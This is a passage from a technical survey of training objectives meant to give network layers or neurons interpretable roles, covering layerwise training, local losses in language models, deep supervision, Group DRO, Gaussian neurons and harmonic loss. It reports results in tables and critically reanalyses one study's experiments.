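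On MNIST, a fully connected network trained this way reached 98.89% accuracy, slightly less than with ordinary training. A convolutional network reached 99.72%, more than the same design achieved with ordinary training. Layerwise training was also faster, taking 24 seconds per pass through the data for the convolutional network instead of 53.

Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, got similar results on ImageNet, a much harder test than MNIST. In the simplest version of their method, they trained each new layer together with a linear classifier, which amounts to using a linear probe as a training objective. The share of images for which the right class was among the classifier's top five guesses rose from about 23% at the first layer to about 80% at the eighth.

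On CIFAR10, this version scored 88.3%, compared with 89.7% for the same network trained as a whole. Belilovsky and colleagues gave the temporary classifiers their own hidden layers to close the gap on ImageNet. The image network VGG-11 then scored 67.6%, compared with 67.9% with ordinary training.

The stronger classifiers make each layer's role less simple, because the layer no longer has to produce features that a linear classifier can use. Yet they eventually led to features that worked better with a linear classifier. Training with linear classifiers made the classes linearly separable sooner, but accuracy levelled off at a lower value in the later layers.

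Training a layer on its own loss can limit the accuracy of later layers. Suppose a layer can pass on only two of three yes-or-no inputs, A, B and C. The correct answer is yes exactly when B and C differ. A linear classifier can get at most 75% from B and C, while A alone matches the answer 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to B and C. Training the layer on its own with a linear classifier therefore favours A, which leaves room for only one of B and C, so no later layer can exceed 80%. Training all the layers together can keep both B and C and reach 100%.

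A wider layer could keep all three inputs, which may be why width helps. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) trained four-layer image networks with a loss that needs no labels, then tested how well the features separated the CIFAR10 classes. Making the networks 32 times wider raised accuracy by 14.76 percentage points with layerwise training and 7.97 with ordinary training. At that width, layerwise training gave higher accuracy than ordinary training in all three runs.

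The reversal came partly from ordinary training losing accuracy late in training. In one run, its accuracy peaked at 77.43% and ended at 75.39%, while the layerwise network reached 78.29% and stayed close to it. The layerwise networks were more accurate despite a higher final training loss. In eight-layer networks, layerwise training remained less accurate than ordinary training, although the gap nearly closed at the greatest width tested.

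### Local losses in language models

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, divided language models into two or four blocks of layers and trained all the blocks together. Each block passes its activations forward, but no gradients pass back between blocks. Every block except the last has a temporary output head and learns to predict the next token from its own activations.

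With the simplest heads, this raised the final loss of a model with 400 million parameters from 2.418 to 2.459 with two blocks and 2.530 with four. The best four-block version, in which the first block also had to predict the token after next, had a loss of 2.480. Training that version took 48% more computation than ordinary training. Moon and colleagues ran each version only once.

When every block learned to predict only the next token, the four blocks had nearly the same loss throughout training, so the first block did almost as well as the whole model. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia, because each block learns to predict the next token itself and does little to prepare features for later blocks. The local losses clearly show that the first block contributed most to the model's performance, but training each block on its own loss also caused this imbalance.

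*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by making every block predict through a copy of the model's final output layer. Only the last block's loss updates this layer. In a model with 2 billion parameters, splitting the layers into four blocks raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 20.93 to 22.21 and lowered average accuracy on six tests from 46.1% to 45.3%.

The method also made the intermediate blocks easier to interpret. In a four-block model with 1.3 billion parameters, the intermediate blocks' predictions matched the final prediction 71% to 75% of the time. When Yin and colleagues applied an ordinary model's output layer to its intermediate layers, agreement was 16% to 51%. The comparison gave the new method an advantage, because its blocks made predictions using their own trained heads, each with two extra layers.

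### Extra losses without separate training

Deep supervision gives hidden layers their own losses but still trains the whole network together. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, attach a classifier to each hidden layer. Leaving out the penalties on large weights, they minimise

total loss = output loss + Σ α_m × max(0, companion loss_m − γ)

The companion loss is the error of the classifier on hidden layer m, and α_m sets its weight in the total loss. If γ is 0.2, a companion loss of 0.5 adds 0.3α_m to the total, while one of 0.15 adds nothing. A hidden layer therefore only has to bring its companion loss down to γ, and the output loss guides the rest of its training.

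Deep supervision improved accuracy in these experiments. The error was 9.78% on CIFAR10 and 0.39% on MNIST, compared with 10.41% and 0.47% for the earlier network whose design Lee and colleagues had adapted. However, *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that attaching simple classifiers to hidden layers can lower accuracy in very deep image networks.

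Lee and colleagues also wanted to make the hidden layers more transparent. Their evidence of greater transparency is a set of first-layer activations for ten images, which they found more intuitive than those of an ordinary network. Each hidden layer still receives gradients from all the later classifiers, so its companion loss does not isolate the layer's contribution the way layerwise training does.

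*Telescopic Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to make a language model's predictions usable at every depth. Each training step trains both the full 20-layer model and a shortened version that stops at a random layer. Perplexity fell smoothly from 81 after one layer to 14.99 after all 20. That final perplexity was about 7% higher than the 13.98 reached by a separately trained model of the full size. Models trained to predict at only three fixed depths had perplexities from about 100 to over 100,000 at the other depths.

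### Training on the worst group

Researchers can also change how the objective combines examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into known groups and replace the average loss with the highest group average:

L = max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ_i, summed over the examples in g

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains a network to minimise the average loss of whichever group of examples has the highest. Suppose one group of 90 examples has a loss of 0.1 each, and another group of 10 has a loss of 1 each. A change to the network raises the first group's loss to 0.2 and lowers the second's to 0.5. The worst-group loss falls from 1 to 0.5, so the change is an improvement under Group DRO, even though it raises the average loss over all 100 examples, which ordinary training minimises,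 from 0.19 to 0.23.

The new objective makes little difference if the network can fit every training example, because the average loss and the worst group's loss are then both close to zero. Test accuracy can still be poor for a small group if the network has memorised that group's few examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by strongly penalising large weights or stopping training early. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on Waterbirds and two other datasets with misleading correlations.

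| Data and settings | Mean, ordinary loss | Mean, Group DRO | Worst group, ordinary loss | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
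| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Comparing Group DRO with ordinary training within a row of the table can exaggerate its benefit, because the strong penalty and early stopping often made ordinary training worse for the smallest groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was still higher than the best ordinary result in the table, by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. On CelebA, the best Group DRO model's mean accuracy was 3 points lower than that of the ordinary model with the best worst-group accuracy.

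Group DRO requires a group label for each training example. It does not give any layer a particular role, though the last-layer experiments described earlier suggest that it mainly changes the output layer.

### A neuron for every training example

Alba and López-Rubio (2026), in *From Latent Space to Training Data*, tried to give roles to single neurons. Their networks have one input and one hidden layer, and compute

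f(x) = Σ a_j exp(−(w_j x + b_j)²) + c

Neuron j activates most strongly at its centre, m_j = −b_j/w_j. Its activation falls on both sides of the centre, and faster if w_j is large. Each network has as many neurons as training examples, N, so every neuron could in principle represent one example. Someone could then recover the training data from the weights by taking each centre as an input and the network's output there as the answer.

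To measure how close a network comes to this, Alba and López-Rubio pair the recovered points with the real ones in the best possible way. The reconstruction error is the average difference in x plus the average difference in y. They add up to three losses to the ordinary fitting loss, which is the mean squared error:

coverage = Σ_i min_j (x_i − m_j)²

separation = Σ_{j<k} exp(−(m_j − m_k)²/τ)

overlap = Σ_i Σ_{j<k} h_j(x_i) h_k(x_i)

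Here h_j is the activation of neuron j, and τ sets the distance at which two centres count as close. The coverage loss is low if every training input has a centre nearby. The separation loss is high if centres are close together, and the overlap loss is high if several neurons have large activations on the same input.

They tested all eight combinations of these losses on random data with x and y between 0 and 1. They used six values of N, five datasets for each value and two sets of starting weights, for a total of 480 training runs. The table gives average reconstruction errors.

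| N | Fitting loss only | With coverage | With separation | With overlap | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.483 | 0.478 | 0.626 | 0.897 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.659 | 0.574 | 0.700 | 1.114 | 0.860 |
| 10 | 0.726 | 0.658 | 0.723 | 1.167 | 0.923 |
| 30 | 0.740 | 0.664 | 0.760 | 1.083 | 1.052 |
| 50 | 0.729 | 0.697 | 0.775 | 1.112 | 1.096 |
| 100 | 0.742 | 0.729 | 0.804 | 1.098 | 1.102 |

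Adding only the coverage loss gave the lowest average error at every size, but the improvement over ordinary training was not statistically significant at any size after correction for multiple comparisons. Including overlap made reconstruction much worse. At N = 30 and above, the combinations that included it put 99% to 100% of the centres outside the range of the data.

Alba and López-Rubio explain this by how training can lower each loss. Moving a neuron's centre far from the data makes its activation tiny on every training input, which lowers the overlap loss. They prove that moving a centre further outside the range can never lower the coverage loss. When they tested separation alone at N = 30, raising τ from 0.001 to 10, so that centres had to be further apart, increased the share of centres outside the range from 49% to 79% and the reconstruction error from 0.686 to 1.778.

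### Equally poor fits

The fitting loss was almost the same with and without overlap, but the networks had hardly fitted the data at all. The similar losses are therefore weak evidence for Alba and López-Rubio's conclusion that overlap moves the centres without harming the fit.

Answers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. A model that ignores x and always predicts the mean of its N training answers has an expected squared error of (1/12)(1 − 1/N). The table compares this error with the reported losses, averaged separately over the four combinations without overlap and the four with overlap.

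| N | Always predicting the mean | Networks without overlap | Networks with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| 30 | 0.081 | 0.086 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.082 | 0.084 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 0.089 |

For N = 10 and above, the networks did no better than always predicting the mean. Small differences could come from the random choice of data, but these networks had enough neurons to bring the loss to zero. For example, a network with a centre at every training input and equal values of w_j can fit any answers exactly with the right a_j. The networks probably fit poorly because they were trained for only 200 passes with a learning rate of 0.001.

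The centres of the ordinary networks also show little sign of learning. The starting values of b_j are as likely to be positive as negative, so about half of the centres start below zero. At the three largest sizes, 50% to 58% of the centres were outside the range after ordinary training, compared with 47% to 52% after training with the coverage loss.

Even the best reconstructions were poor. For N = 30, coverage training had an error of 0.664. Someone who knew only the range of the data could do better by spacing 30 centres evenly between 0 and 1 and guessing 0.5 for every answer. Their expected error would be about 0.28 (0.25 in y and 0.03 in x).

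The overlap loss was also far larger than the others. It adds up a product for every pair of neurons on every training input, or 13,050 products at N = 30. Each product can be as large as 1, so even with its weight of 0.01, the overlap loss can reach 130, while the fitting loss was about 0.09. Alba and López-Rubio used the same weight for all three losses and acknowledge that this cannot fully separate the effect of a loss from the choice of its weight.

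Centres can stay within the data and still avoid overlap. If they are 0.1 apart and every w_j is 30, each neuron's activation at its neighbour's centre is exp(−9), or about 0.0001. The weights started no larger than 1, so training was probably too short to narrow the neurons this much.

The proof about coverage still holds, and the experiments show that a loss which pushes neurons apart can push them out of the data. But the experiments do not show that overlap would do this in a network that had learned its task, or that coverage would help such a network.

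### Output weights as class centres

*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes how the output layer turns features into probabilities. An ordinary output layer multiplies the features x by a list of weights w_i to get a score for each class i. The probability of the correct class approaches 1 only if its score keeps growing relative to the others, so training can increase the weights without limit.

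Harmonic loss uses the distance between the features and the weights instead:

d_i = ‖w_i − x‖

p_i = (1/d_iⁿ) / Σ_j (1/d_jⁿ)

The loss is still −log p for the correct class, and n controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. If n = 2 and there are two classes, at distances 1 and 2, the nearer class has probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. A class's probability reaches 1 when the features match its weights exactly, so the weights can settle at the centre of the class.

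Baek and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a network that had no hidden layers. It scored 92.49% with harmonic loss and 92.50% with ordinary loss. The harmonic weights for each digit looked like an image of that digit and were almost zero around the edges, while the ordinary weights had no such clear form.

They also trained two versions of GPT-2 small, and the one trained with harmonic loss had a slightly lower validation loss, 3.146 against 3.159. Its maximum learning rate was ten times higher, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function. In the harmonic model, pairs such as "jump" and "jumped" formed more regular patterns in the word embeddings. Each model used the same weights for its embeddings and its output layer, so harmonic loss acted directly on these embeddings. The result does not show that the layers in between were easier to understand.

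### Does the network use the role it was given?

A loss can give a neuron a recognisable property without making the network depend on that neuron. In the Gaussian networks, the coverage loss depends on w_j and b_j but not on the neuron's output weight, a_j. If a_j is zero, the neuron has no effect on any prediction, yet its centre can still be exactly on a training input. The centre then helps someone recover the data but doesn't explain how the network makes predictions.

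The class centres in harmonic loss are more directly involved in the calculation, because the network computes its probabilities from the distance to each centre. The MNIST network has no hidden layers, so its centres can be viewed as images. In a deeper network, each centre is a list of feature values, and a researcher would still have to find out what those features represent.

In layerwise training, the temporary classifier has the same limits as any other probe, so a layer's own loss does not show whether the finished network depends on that layer.

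A layer can also meet its objective through a shortcut. Moon and colleagues added a loss that rewarded a block for distinguishing the right continuation of a text from wrong ones, which was meant to make the block's activations useful for predicting later text. The block could do this by using the text's position and the document it came from. In a two-block model with 125 million parameters, the additional loss widened the gap to ordinary training from 0.028 to 0.154.
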